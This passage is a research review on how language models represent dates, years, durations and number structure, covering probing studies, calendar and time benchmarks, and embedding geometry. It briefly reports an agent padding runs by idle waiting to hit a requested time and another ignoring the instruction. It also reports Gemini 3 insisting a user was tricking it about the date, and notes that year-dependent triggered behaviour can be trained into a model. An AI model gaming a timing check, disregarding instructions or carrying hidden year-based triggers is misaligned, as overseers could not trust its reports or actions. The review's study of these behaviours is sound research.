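The researchers' conclusion that larger models reassemble dates earlier is roughly true for past and future dates, but not for those from 2010–2025. The researchers attribute the delay for present-day dates to uneven splitting of the prefix 20, but Qwen's tokeniser always splits numbers into single digits.

The choice of dates offers a simpler explanation. Dates from a 15-year period have similar years, so the probe often needs the month and day to tell two of them apart. Dates drawn from four or more centuries usually have very different years, so a probe could separate them using only a rough estimate of the year. Layer 4 of the largest model may therefore not yet hold a complete date.

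Bhatia and colleagues also traced the order in which Llama 3 combines the pieces of a date. When the model was asked whether 03122025 is a valid date, their method found that 25, 220 and 031 became active in that order in layers 26 and 27, followed by the answer "yes". Across 100 dates in six formats, the order usually differed from year, month, day. However, the method chooses the path that scores highest on a formula whose weights the researchers set themselves. The formula rewards certain orders and penalises large jumps, so it partly shapes the result. The researchers say they have not validated this use of the method.

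### Five languages and three calendars

In *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) asked whether fragmentation or the internal layout of years better predicts success. They took 750 English questions about date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events, and translated them into German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa. They used four date formats per language, for a total of 15,000 questions. Some used the Islamic or Chinese lunar calendar instead of the Gregorian calendar.

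They tested 20 models without written reasoning or examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of them.

| Model | English | German | Chinese | Arabic | Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.3 | 70.0 | 66.0 | 71.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 63.7 | 64.0 | 64.7 | 57.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7 | 64.3 | 65.0 | 49.0 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 54.7 | 46.0 | 56.7 | 41.3 | 9.0 |
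| Qwen3 14B | 19.0 | 27.7 | 9.7 | 25.3 | 2.3 |

Most models did worst in Hausa, which has by far the least training text of the five languages. But the scores probably reflect more than skill with dates, since Qwen3 14B scored much lower than the smaller Qwen3 4B, and GPT-4o scored lower in English than in Arabic.

The researchers adjusted the weights in the fragmentation ratio to match five graduate students' judgments of how severe various splits were. They measured linearity, the other predictor, by how well a linear probe could read the parts of a date from a model's activations. To probe for the year, they averaged the activations for each year from 1990 to 2024 over several formats. With only 35 years and thousands of dimensions, a linear probe can easily reach a high R² unless researchers test it on years left out of training.

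Across models, more fragmentation correlated strongly with lower accuracy on date arithmetic in Hausa (−0.97) and Arabic (−0.89), but only weakly in English (−0.17). Linearity correlated with accuracy on all three tasks at 0.77 in English, 0.75 in Chinese, 0.44 in German, 0.34 in Arabic and 0.10 in Hausa. The layout of years usually mattered more than the layout of months or days.

To compare the two predictors directly, Bhatia and colleagues fitted a regression to 285,000 answers from 19 models:

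correct answer ~ fragmentation × linearity × resource level + question + model.

The multiplication signs let each predictor's effect depend on the others. Resource level separates Arabic and Hausa from the three languages with more training text. The last two terms account for some questions being harder and some models being weaker in general.

Both predictors are in standard deviations, so their coefficients are comparable. In Arabic and Hausa, the coefficient for fragmentation was −0.126, so more fragmentation went with more errors. In English, German and Chinese it was only 0.009, while the coefficient for linearity was 0.087. The researchers suggest that models with little training text in a language struggle to recognise the parts of a date, and that once a model can recognise them, success depends more on a well-ordered representation of years.

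Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that the regression shows an association, not a cause. They did not change how a model splits dates or arranges years. A model that has learned more from English text might arrange years in a straighter line and also answer better, without using the line to calculate. Rarer terms also tend to be more fragmented. Islamic month names, for example, are more fragmented than Gregorian ones and less common in training text.

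Gemma 3's reported average fragmentation ratio for Gregorian dates is 0.33 in Hausa and 0.44 in English, so more fragmentation cannot explain why it does worse in Hausa. The same amount of fragmentation may hurt its performance more in Hausa, or it may be worse at interpreting the questions in Hausa.

The evidence is weaker than the number of answers suggests. With 19 models and five languages, there are at most 95 separate measurements of linearity, and only two of the languages are low-resource. A better test would give one model the same dates split in different ways, much as Singh and Strouse used commas to regroup the digits of long numbers. To test linearity, researchers could change the positions of years in the activations and check whether the answers change as predicted.

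### Leap years, month lengths and other calendars

Date arithmetic needs rules beyond ordinary addition. Sixty days after 5 January 1225 is 6 March, because January has 26 days left and February had 28 that year. None of these studies traces how a model finds the length of a month or decides whether a year is a leap year. The question in *Date Fragments* writes the starting date as 05/01/1225, which could also mean 1 May. For that reading, the answer key wrongly accepts 29 June instead of 30 June.

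Converting between calendars is harder because their years and months don't line up. An Islamic year has 12 lunar months and 354 or 355 days, as *An ethnoarithmetic excursion into the Javanese calendar* (2020) explains, so its dates move about 11 days earlier in the Gregorian calendar each year. The Hebrew calendar adds a 13th month in leap years. The conversion program in *Properties of the Hebrew Calendar* (2022) turns a date into a count of days from a fixed starting point, then turns that count into a date in the other calendar. A model that answers immediately must either do something equivalent in its activations or recall matching dates.

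*SPAN* (Miao, Fu and Wei, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on conversions between the Gregorian calendar and five others: the Chinese lunar, Hebrew, Islamic, Persian and Indian Shaka calendars. Average accuracy was 34.5% for dates from 1960 to 2060. The models did worse on future dates and when converting into the Gregorian calendar rather than out of it. Both patterns would make sense if models partly rely on remembered dates. A system in which a model wrote code and called a conversion tool reached 95.31% accuracy.

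The Japanese calendar counts years from the start of each emperor's era. *Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?* (2025) found models that answered "Heisei 37", although the Heisei era ended in its 31st year. Heisei 37 would be 2025, which is year 7 of the next era, Reiwa, so the models had continued the count correctly but missed the change of era. Japanese models also gave some birth years in the Gregorian calendar even after three examples in the Japanese one. In the one model with public training data, errors in calendar arithmetic seemed linked to Japanese year expressions missing from that data.

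Some systems avoid the problem by using ordinary software to convert dates. *Fanar-Sadiq* (2026), a question-answering system for Islamic topics, uses a rule-based tool for Islamic dates. It also warns users that the date may differ by a day, because some authorities start the month when people sight the new moon.

### Date arithmetic in recent models

*When 1+1 ≠ 2* (November 2026) is a benchmark that combines dates with clock times. Some questions involve clock changes, since one minute after 1:59 can be 3:00 when clocks go forward, and an hour can occur twice when they go back. Others involve the international date line, week numbers, working days and unusual time zones such as Nepal's, which is 5 hours 45 minutes ahead of UTC.

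OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano answered 73.2% of 500 realistically worded questions correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered 57.8%. The four open models with valid results, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters, scored between 10.2% and 28.0%. Answers had to match exactly, so some errors came from formatting, but clearer formatting instructions did not reliably improve accuracy. On artificial questions, they raised Phi-4's share of properly formatted answers from 74.6% to 97.8%, while its accuracy fell from 40.8% to 35.8%.

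After further training on 60,011 artificial examples, open models scored between 74.6% and 86.6% on new questions of the same kind, but only 36.6% to 45.2% on the realistic questions. They had probably learned the patterns of the training questions better than the calendar rules behind them.

The benchmark does not include the strongest models of late 2026. Those models make almost no errors on sums of up to 100 digits when they reason in writing, so they probably do much better on dates too, especially when they can run code.

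## Do models know what year it is and how much time has passed?

A language model has to infer the current year from its training data unless the prompt gives the date. A prompt can easily change the year the model states when asked, but the year implied by its verb tenses usually stays close to the end of the training data. Models also learn from text how long things usually take, but they can estimate how long they have been running only from clues such as timestamps and the amount of text.

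### Two measures of the present

Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured a model's present in two ways.

The associative current year comes from verb tense. The researchers gave models prompts such as "In 1960 there" and "In 2030 there", and compared the probability of past forms (was, were) with that of present and future forms (is, are, will). The associative year is the first one for which

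p(past) < p(present or future).

A model that prefers "was" after "In 2022 there" but "is" or "will" after "In 2023 there" has an associative year of 2023.

A model's declarative current year is the year it states when asked, averaged over ten prompts such as "As of today, what is the year?"

In 13 base models, the associative year differed from the training cutoff (the date when the training data ends) by 0.85 years on average. An earlier method, which picks the month whose version of a set of texts a model predicts best, was off by 2.71 years on average.

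The average error makes the new method look more precise than the test can show, because all 13 cutoffs fall in either 2020 or 2023. Always answering 2023 would give an average error of only 1.15 years. More convincingly, the measure separates the two groups, giving the five older models associative years of 2019 or 2020 and the eight newer ones years from 2021 to 2024.

Knowledge of events gives a less clear signal. Van Adrichem and colleagues prompted two sizes of the open model OLMo 2 with phrases such as "During the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles, there", which refers to 2028, and the models still favoured the past tense. Asked for the latest Nobel laureates, Olympic hosts and heads of government, the base versions gave the answer current at their cutoff only 4% of the time and an outdated one 81% of the time.

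The associative year seems to come from how often each year appears with each tense in the training text. OLMo 2 learns from two collections of text, one after the other. Training on the second raised the 1-billion-parameter model's associative year from 2021 to 2023, and the year implied by simple counts of years and verbs also rose.

The declarative year becomes consistent only when the model learns to follow instructions. Before that, the small OLMo 2 gave an average year of 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across the ten prompts. After fine-tuning on example conversations, it answered 2023 every time. When the researchers removed all examples containing numbers of 1000 or more, it consistently answered 2021 instead. The years in the conversations therefore helped determine which year the model gave, but it didn't need them to answer consistently.

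### What controls the two years

Van Adrichem and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find what controls tense in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. From layer 4 to layer 22, a single direction in the activation at the year's last token was enough to control tense. When they replaced the activation's component along that direction with the component from another year, the tense changed to suit that year. A random direction had no such effect, and the search found no such direction in a model with random weights.

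This direction may not encode the present year. The prompts used years from 1000 to 4000, so a rough idea of the number's size would be enough to classify most of them correctly. In early layers, the swap also worked more than 90% of the time with numbers from arithmetic prompts, such as the 1789 in "732 - 1 + 1789 is". This would make sense if the direction represented the size of any four-digit number and later layers added the boundary between past and future. In later layers, the swap worked much less well with numbers from arithmetic prompts, so the direction there seems more specific to dates.

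For the declarative year, the researchers switched off attention or MLP outputs at one token, five layers at a time. They tried four wordings, including "What is the current year?" and "Date today:". Which tokens and layers mattered depended on the wording. The first token was often the most influential even when it had nothing to do with time, probably because attention heads tend to attend to the first token of any text. When the researchers used the same method on the tense task, the tokens that mattered were consistently the year in early layers and the final token in late ones.

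The two answers therefore seem to come from different processes. But switching off whole layers is a coarse test, and the researchers did not run distributed alignment search on the declarative questions, so a shared direction for the stated year could still exist.

### Changing a model's present

Developers often put the current date in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned a small OLMo 2 model with a date in its system prompt, then tested it with every year from 1900 to 2250. The model's declarative year matched the year in the prompt in 94.6% of cases, while its associative year matched in 1.7%.

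They also tried changing the model itself, either by fine-tuning it on conversations in which they had shifted every year by the same amount or by weight editing, which makes a small, targeted change to a model's weights. The table gives the stated year first and the year implied by tense second.

| Method | Target 1988 | Target 2041 | Target 2223 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 1988, 2022 | 2041, 2024 | 2223, 2023 |
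| Fine-tuning on shifted years | 1988, 2020 | 2041, 2040 | 2223, 2022 |
| Editing the stated year | 1988, 2023 | 2041, 2020 | 2223, 2020 |
| Editing links between years and tenses | 2023, 1988 | 2023, 2041 | 2022, 2223 |

Editing a model's weights can change either year with almost no effect on the other. Making both edits in one model would be a natural next test.

Fine-tuning moved the associative year forward more easily than back. It reached 2050 when the target was 2058, but stayed at 2020 for targets from 1988 to 2017. The models with targets of 2041 and 2058 were less successful than their associative years suggest. Their tense probabilities across all years fitted the new present worse than those of the other shifted models.

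Newer and larger models respond to the system prompt in different ways. The percentages show how often each year exactly matched the one in the prompt.

| Model | Declarative year | Associative year |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Qwen3.5 27B's associative year exactly matched more than half of the targets, so Van Adrichem and colleagues' conclusion that prompting fails across model families is too strong for that model. Gemma 3 4B changed its tense more reliably than its stated year. The researchers did not test the much larger commercial systems of late 2026.

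### When a model rejects the date

A model that states the right date may still treat part of the recent past as the future. When the small OLMo 2 is told that the year is 2041, it answers 2041 if asked, but it uses verb tenses as if the year were 2024. It would therefore still favour "will" after "In 2030 there". The experiments tested only verb tense, but the older present could plausibly also affect a model's reasoning about whether an election has taken place or a product is on sale. Li and colleagues' similarity ratings of years suggest a reference point in the recent past, which is further evidence that a model's present can affect more than the date it states.

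In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. According to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'*, the model kept replying that the year was 2024 and that he was trying to trick it, even after he showed it news articles and screenshots of search results. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model had no internet connection at first, and that it accepted the date and apologised once it could look up current information.

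Van Adrichem and colleagues cite a similar report from the software developer Simon Willison. He asked another Google model about events in December 2024, and its response described the date as being in the future, although the model's documented training cutoff was June 2025.

These cases do not show which process was at fault. Gemini 3 stated the wrong year, so the problem was not limited to verb tense. A model may also be more likely to accept the year from a system prompt than from evidence a user presents.

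A model's uncertainty about the date can also be a security problem, because training can make a model behave differently depending on what year it appears to be.

### How long will a task take?

Models learn a lot about durations from text. Gupta and Shenk (2026) found in *Time in the Residual Stream* that seven open models represent planning periods from one day to 500 years on a roughly logarithmic scale. But a model can't work out how long it will take to write a program just from how long people take.

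A language model has no direct information about its own speed. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip and 20 seconds on a home computer. Garikaparthi asked four models to estimate how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, such as debugging, summarising and writing, then timed the models on those tasks.

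| Model | Median estimate divided by actual time | Correlation with actual time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 |

Only the two OpenAI models gave estimates that were 4 to 7 times too long, although the paper's summary reports this range without limiting it to them. The open models' estimates were usually too low and had no reliable relationship with the actual times.

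GPT-5's estimates of duration may depend partly on how difficult a task sounds. In 11 pairs where the harder-sounding task was quicker, it picked the slower task only twice. Estimates made after a task were no more reliable. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for replies that took 8 seconds, and 30 seconds for multi-step tasks that took 10 minutes.

*Your agents are not time aware* (2026), an early report on the AgentTime benchmark, suggests that the long estimates only partly reflect the time a person would need. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave estimates for a skilled human that were 3 to 4 times longer than those they gave for themselves, so they do allow for being faster than people, but not by enough.

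### Working for a requested time

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), the full benchmark, tests newer systems on 222 tasks in coding, computer use and research. The models worked as agents, taking many steps and using tools, including a clock, but their forecasts were still mostly too high. The researchers also told them to work for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours.

| Result | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
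|---|---|---|---|
| Runs within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Typical factor by which runs missed it | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long | 1.9 times | 5.0 times | 12.1 times |

Fable mostly worked for as long as the task seemed to need, regardless of the instruction. Astra kept time well, though in 14 of the 158 runs that the researchers could classify, it did so by deliberately waiting after it appeared to have finished.

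Astra could check a real clock, so its accuracy is not evidence of an internal one. When models estimated the length of a finished run from its transcript, removing the time information made the typical error 5 times as large for Sol, 2.5 times for Astra and 1.9 times for Fable.

The early report found that estimates at the end of a session still had a correlation of 0.4 with the actual time after controlling for transcript length. It concludes that agents track more than the number of tokens. But the sessions were full of timestamps and messages such as "Finished in 2.34s", which could explain the remaining correlation.

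### Temporal illusions and slowed melodies

People's sense of duration depends on what happens during it. An evening with nothing to do feels longer than a busy one. In *The Machine's Internal Clock*, Bao and Srikumar (2026) tested whether language models make similar judgments. They wrote 6,684 pairs of short stories based on five illusions of duration like this one and asked which event felt longer, either to the character or to the reader. They compared 14 models with 60 people on 250 pairs.

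People showed the expected illusion in seven of the ten combinations of illusion and viewpoint. The models' answers went in the same direction in all seven, but across all ten the models chose the expected story more often than people did, by an average of 17 percentage points. People answered that the empty evening felt longer to the character 70% of the time, and the models did so 84% of the time. Most of the effects remained after the researchers removed words that gave away the intended answer.

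A model could produce these results without an internal clock, despite the paper's title. The stories describe durations instead of making the model wait, and a model can learn from novels, diaries and psychology articles that boredom makes time drag. Bao and Srikumar studied only the models' answers and written reasoning, and left internal representations for future work.

Audio provides a more direct test because the input has a duration. *Psychophysics of Duration Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Abbood, Fu and Collier, 2026) tested whether 21 models that accept sound could recognise familiar tunes at different speeds. People can typically recognise a tune when each note lasts between 160 and 1,280 milliseconds. When notes last longer than a second or two, most people hear separate notes instead of a melody.

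No model could reliably name the tunes without labelled examples. With examples at 320 milliseconds per note, seven models passed the entry test, and most of them did best at speeds within the human range. But when the researchers changed the speed of the examples, the models' best speed shifted with it. The apparent limit therefore depended largely on the prompt, unlike the human limit, which is a property of the listener.

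Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, still recognising about 80% of the tunes at 3,600 milliseconds per note. It may have worked out the sequence of pitches, as trained musicians can, without hearing the notes as a melody. The researchers could not check this because they had no access to the model's internals.

### Is there an internal signal of elapsed time?

An ordinary language model receives tokens and their order, but not the time at which each one arrives. Running the same text through the same model on a slower computer takes longer but produces essentially the same activations, so the activations cannot indicate how many seconds have passed unless the input contains a clue.

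The number of tokens is one clue to how much time has passed. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) asked six open models which of two chatbot replies had taken longer to generate at a constant speed. The models were right 67 to 92% of the time, and 93 to 100% when they also received the token counts. But token counts are a poor guide to how long a user takes, because someone can spend ten minutes on one sentence or paste a whole article in a second, and the model does no computation while it waits.

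*Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that linear probes can estimate how far a model has got through its written reasoning. The researchers caution that the probes may partly be picking up token position and the expected length of the text. Diffusion language models produce text by refining it over many steps, and *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) reports that probes could recover the current step from the activation at a single token.

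Both signals measure progress through a computation, not seconds. No study appears to have searched an ordinary language model's activations for elapsed clock time. Unless the model has an outside clue, such a search should find only what can be inferred from the text and its length.

Some researchers therefore give models the time without writing it in the prompt. *Engram Injection* (2026) turns the current time into 31 numbers and feeds them into nearly every layer of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Thirty of them are sines and cosines on scales from 2 seconds to a week, much like the periodic features that models develop for numbers, and the last is a logarithm. *ChronoState* (2026) gives a model the elapsed time, so that the same text can call for different actions after different delays.

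A model that is given the time may still not use it well. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2026) tested whether agents look something up again when their information may be out of date. Even with timestamps, no model scored above 65% on a measure of agreement with people's judgments. Further training for this purpose helped, but changing the prompt made little difference for most models.

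## Where do these structures come from in training?

Much of the structure comes from simple statistics of the training text. Months that are close together in the year appear together more often, which is enough to arrange their vectors in a circle. For numbers, the peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the Fourier spectrum of their embeddings follow from how often each number appears. Whether a probe can read a number's last digit from its embedding depends on more than these frequencies, including the surrounding text, the design of the network and the tokeniser.

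### Why the months form a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from word embeddings such as word2vec, which learn only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. For words i and j, they measure this with

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j),

where P_i and P_j are the probabilities of the two words and P_ij is the probability of finding them near each other. The result is 0 if the words meet only by chance, and 0.67 if they meet twice as often as that.

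In English Wikipedia, the value for two months depends almost entirely on the interval between them, so January and February have about the same value as November and December. In a table of all twelve months, each row is therefore roughly the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front.

To see why this gives a circle, suppose that the value is 1 for a month with itself, ½ for neighbouring months, ¼ for months two apart, and so on down to 1/64 for months six apart. The real values also fall roughly exponentially, except for the value of a month with itself. The embeddings come from the table's main patterns. A pattern assigns a number v to each month so that multiplying by the table only rescales it:

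Σⱼ M_ij vⱼ = λvᵢ.

The factor λ is the pattern's strength. A wave that completes one cycle per year has this property. Let v = cos(30° × m), where m is the number of months after January. January then has the value 1, its neighbours have 0.866, and July has −1. The sum for January is

1 + 2(½ × 0.866 + ¼ × 0.5 + 0 − 1/16 × 0.5 − 1/32 × 0.866) − 1/64 = 1.984.

April's own value is 0, and the contributions from March and May cancel, as do those from every other pair of months equally far from April, so the sum is 0. For July, whose own value is −1, the sum is −1.984. Each sum is 1.984 times the month's own value, so the result is the same wave, 1.984 times as large. The matching sine wave has the same strength because it is the same wave shifted by three months.

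Each pattern supplies one coordinate of the embeddings, with a size proportional to √λ. The leading pair gives

0.575 × (cos 30°m, sin 30°m),

which puts January at (0.575, 0), April at (0, 0.575) and July at (−0.575, 0). These points lie on a circle. Faster waves add smaller circles.

| Cycles per year | Strength λ | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.984 | 0.575 |
| 2 | 0.984 | 0.405 |
| 3 | 0.609 | 0.319 |

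Another pattern is the same for every month, so it disappears when researchers subtract the average. The wave with two cycles bends the circle into the saddle shape seen in three-dimensional plots.

Karkada and colleagues found the predicted circle both in word embeddings from Wikipedia and in Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with about 2 billion parameters. In the word embeddings, "May" is out of place because it is also a verb. The same distortion appears in Gemma when the input is only the name of the month, but when the name follows "The month of the year is", the distortion fades from layer to layer.

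### Why years form an open curve

Years also appear together more often when they are close, and how often again depends mainly on the interval between them. But years don't wrap around, so in a range from 1700 to 2020, the first and last years each have neighbours on only one side. As a result, the patterns no longer come in the pairs with equal periods that a circle requires.

If the link between two years weakens slowly as the interval between them grows, the strongest pattern completes about half a cycle over the whole range, rising from −1 to 1. The next pattern completes a full cycle, rising from −1 to 1 and falling back. If we plot the second pattern against the first and ignore their different strengths, the first year is at (−1, −1), the middle year at (0, 1) and the last year at (1, −1). The years form an arch with open ends, and patterns with more cycles add ripples to it.

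The word embeddings follow this curve except for kinks around the two world wars, which have unusually many Wikipedia articles. Gemma also represents years with the same final digits, such as 1735 and 1835, more similarly than the theory predicts, because its tokeniser splits numbers into single digits.

These waves also help explain why linear probes can read dates from language models. A weighted sum of enough waves approximates a straight line, so a probe can recover the year even if the model has no separate direction for time.

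### Months without direct links

The circle of months doesn't depend on sentences that mention two months. Karkada and colleagues edited the table of word co-occurrences used to build their word embeddings, setting every entry for a pair of months to 0, as if months appeared together only by chance. They then built embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. They describe this test as removing all sentences that mention two months, but they did not retrain a language model on filtered text.

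They attribute the result to other seasonal words. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" appears more often near "August". Each seasonal word strengthens the same yearly pattern, while the edit changes only 144 of the table's 625 million entries. With 1,000 dimensions, the embeddings keep only the strongest patterns, so they retain the yearly pattern and lose most of the edit's effect.

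As a check, the researchers built a small table from the months and ten highly seasonal words, again without links between months. The months formed a circle. When the researchers replaced the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen", the months did not even appear in order.

### Does the explanation apply to language models?

Language models learn from much more than pairs of words, so the derivation does not prove that the circles in these models have the same origin. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that average attention between words correlates strongly with how often the words appear together, which suggests a connection.

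In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) use the same approach to predict the shape that categories form in language models. The strongest pattern should reflect only how general a word is, the next should separate broad groups such as plants and animals, and weaker ones should separate birds from fish. They find this order in Gemma 2B.

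Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extend the theory to other symmetries in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. They derive the circle of fifths from the chords in 371 Bach chorales and find it in ChordBERT, a small model of chord sequences. For stars, the symmetry is rotation of the sky. If the link between two stars depends only on the angle between them, the stars' vectors should form a sphere with finer patterns on top, much as the faster waves add to the circle of months. The researchers found these patterns in the predicted order in five of seven language models. In Mistral Large 2, a 123-billion-parameter model, the angle explained about half the variation in similarity among 188 stars and constellations.

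The star result confirms that large models have this shape but doesn't establish the cause, because the researchers used similarities between activations instead of word counts. They also found a weaker sphere in the text of four astronomy books. But they had chosen those books from a set of 24 because the word counts in them correlated with positions in the sky, so some resemblance to a sphere was likely.

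### Peaks in every system

An even simpler source of regularity in number embeddings is how often each number appears in text. Fu and colleagues counted the occurrences of each number from 0 to 999 in a body of text, applied a Fourier transform to the counts, and found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, with no model involved. A preference for round numbers would produce such peaks. For example, if 20, 30 and 40 are all more common than their neighbours, the pattern in the counts repeats every ten numbers.

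The researchers found the same peaks in every system they examined, including Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3, language models with other architectures such as Mamba, and the older word embeddings GloVe and FastText. However, the peaks may not be universal, since Kadlčík and colleagues saw little sign of waves in OLMo 2 32B.

As Fu and colleagues' artificial embedding showed, a linear classifier may be unable to read the remainder despite a peak. Their theorem says that this can happen with a peak of any size, and that the best linear classifier can be as close to guessing as one likes. A version with only the numbers 0 to 9 shows why. It places them on a line at

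e(n) = (remainder of n after division by 2) + B × (n ÷ 2, rounded down).

| B | Even numbers | Odd numbers | Best result with one cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 | 1, 4, 7, 10, 13 | 6 of 10 |

The average odd number is 1 unit above the average even number in both rows, so their peaks at period 2 are equally high. But in the second row, even and odd numbers alternate along the line, so with 1,000 numbers instead of ten, the best cutoff would classify only 501 correctly. The peak depends on the distance between the group averages, while a classifier also needs each group to be compact enough to separate from the others.

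The theorem's other claim, that no linear probe can beat chance without a peak, is true only of probes that rely on differences between averages. Suppose the numbers 0 to 5 lie on a line at −1, 0, −1, 0, 2 and 0. The even and odd numbers both average 0, so there is no peak at period 2, but a cutoff at −0.5 still correctly classifies five of the six as even or odd. This error does not affect the main result, that a peak is not enough.

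### Four networks trained on the same text

To find out what makes remainders readable, Fu and colleagues trained networks with roughly 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of educational web text. The table shows how well a linear probe could read a number's last digit from its embedding, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The Transformer, which uses attention heads, is the design most language models use. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are newer designs that process text in order and keep a running memory, as does the older LSTM, from 1997. Muon and AdamW are methods of adjusting a network's weights during training.

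| Network | Trained with Muon | Trained with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | not tested | about 0 |

The LSTM failed even though its peak at period 10 was larger than the Transformer's. Its spectrum closely resembled that of the number counts, so its embeddings may contain little about numbers except how common they are. The LSTM was also smaller than the other networks, but reducing it from 12 layers to four made no difference, so its size probably doesn't explain the failure.

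Residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, raised the LSTM's scores substantially, to 39 for the last digit and 85 for telling even from odd. A network that reads text in order can therefore learn readable remainders. Word2vec, which has no layers of this kind, scored 29.3 for the last digit on the same text.

### Which parts of the text matter?

Fu and colleagues then changed what the Transformer could learn from. In some runs they limited how much text or how many numbers it could use at once, and in others they replaced the numbers in the text.

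| Change | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| At most 64 tokens of context | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers visible together | 53.0 |
| Only 1 number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| At most 2 tokens of context | 40.6 |
| Number sequences swapped between documents | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced at random, with overall frequencies kept | about 0 |

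The peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 remained in every run, including the last, so how often each number appears is enough to produce them. Readable remainders also require information about where numbers appear.

The words around a number provide much of this information. Swapping number sequences between documents, which keeps the order of the numbers but separates them from their text, lowers the score by about two thirds. Other numbers help too, since the score rises steadily as the model can use more of them together. The experiments don't show which phrases matter, though words such as "roughly", which often come before round numbers, may be among them.

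Readable remainders may also help a model learn arithmetic. When the researchers trained two of these models further on sums of six- and nine-digit numbers, the one first trained on unchanged text learned faster than the one first trained on random numbers. But the second model had also been unable to learn anything else about numbers from text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of remainders.

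### Learning the same structure from sums

Models can also learn to represent numbers' remainders in a readable form without training on ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained Transformers from scratch only on addition, using a tokeniser with one token for each number up to 999.

For longer numbers, this tokeniser makes remainders part of the task. In 123,700 + 456,600 = 580,300, the last tokens add up to 1,300, but the model has to write 300 and carry 1. In general, each output token is

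c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000,

where a and b are the corresponding tokens of the two numbers and "mod 1000" means the remainder after division by 1,000. A number's remainder after division by 1,000 determines its remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, because all three divide 1,000. These models also use the same vectors for reading and writing numbers, so training on the output directly shapes the number embeddings. In models trained on numbers of up to nine digits, a probe could read all three remainders almost perfectly, with either method of adjusting the weights.

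When every number and every sum fitted into one token, no sum had to wrap around. The embeddings varied with the training method and the random starting weights, and probes stayed near chance. Only one of the two AdamW runs learned to solve new sums.

The length of the numbers is not the main reason for the difference. In another experiment, models trained on six-digit sums developed readable remainders when the tokeniser split numbers into groups of three digits, but not when it gave most numbers a single token.

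The remainders a model learns also depend on the number base. Models trained on sums in bases 10 and 15 learn remainders that suit those bases, but in base 16, probes couldn't read any remainder, not even whether a number was odd. Fu and colleagues suggest this is because the task splits into separate problems for 2 and 5 in base 10, and for 3 and 5 in base 15, but can't be split this way in base 16, since 2 is the only prime factor of 16.

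### What a shared pattern shows

In their plain-language summary, Fu et al. call the peaks "a weak diagnostic" because a peak may reflect the training text rather than the model. In the paper, they cite studies by Nanda et al. and Zhou et al. as examples of inferring too much from a spectrum.

The criticism that the waves are only a by-product of how often each number appears in the training text is too broad. Both studies also removed waves from their models and found that accuracy fell, which would not happen if the waves were only a by-product. The criticism applies better to claims based on spectra alone. For example, Štefánik and colleagues found that different model families develop equivalent waves, but similar number frequencies in the training text could explain part of that agreement. Their probes are better evidence because they could usually recover exact numbers.

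The same problem affects broader claims such as the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical picture of the world. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) describes work in which much of the apparent convergence disappeared after researchers corrected for model size and the number of layers compared, although models still increasingly agreed on which items are close neighbours. Such agreement can be partial, as in Fu and colleagues' LSTM and Transformer, which have the same peaks even though a probe can read the last digit only from the Transformer's embeddings.

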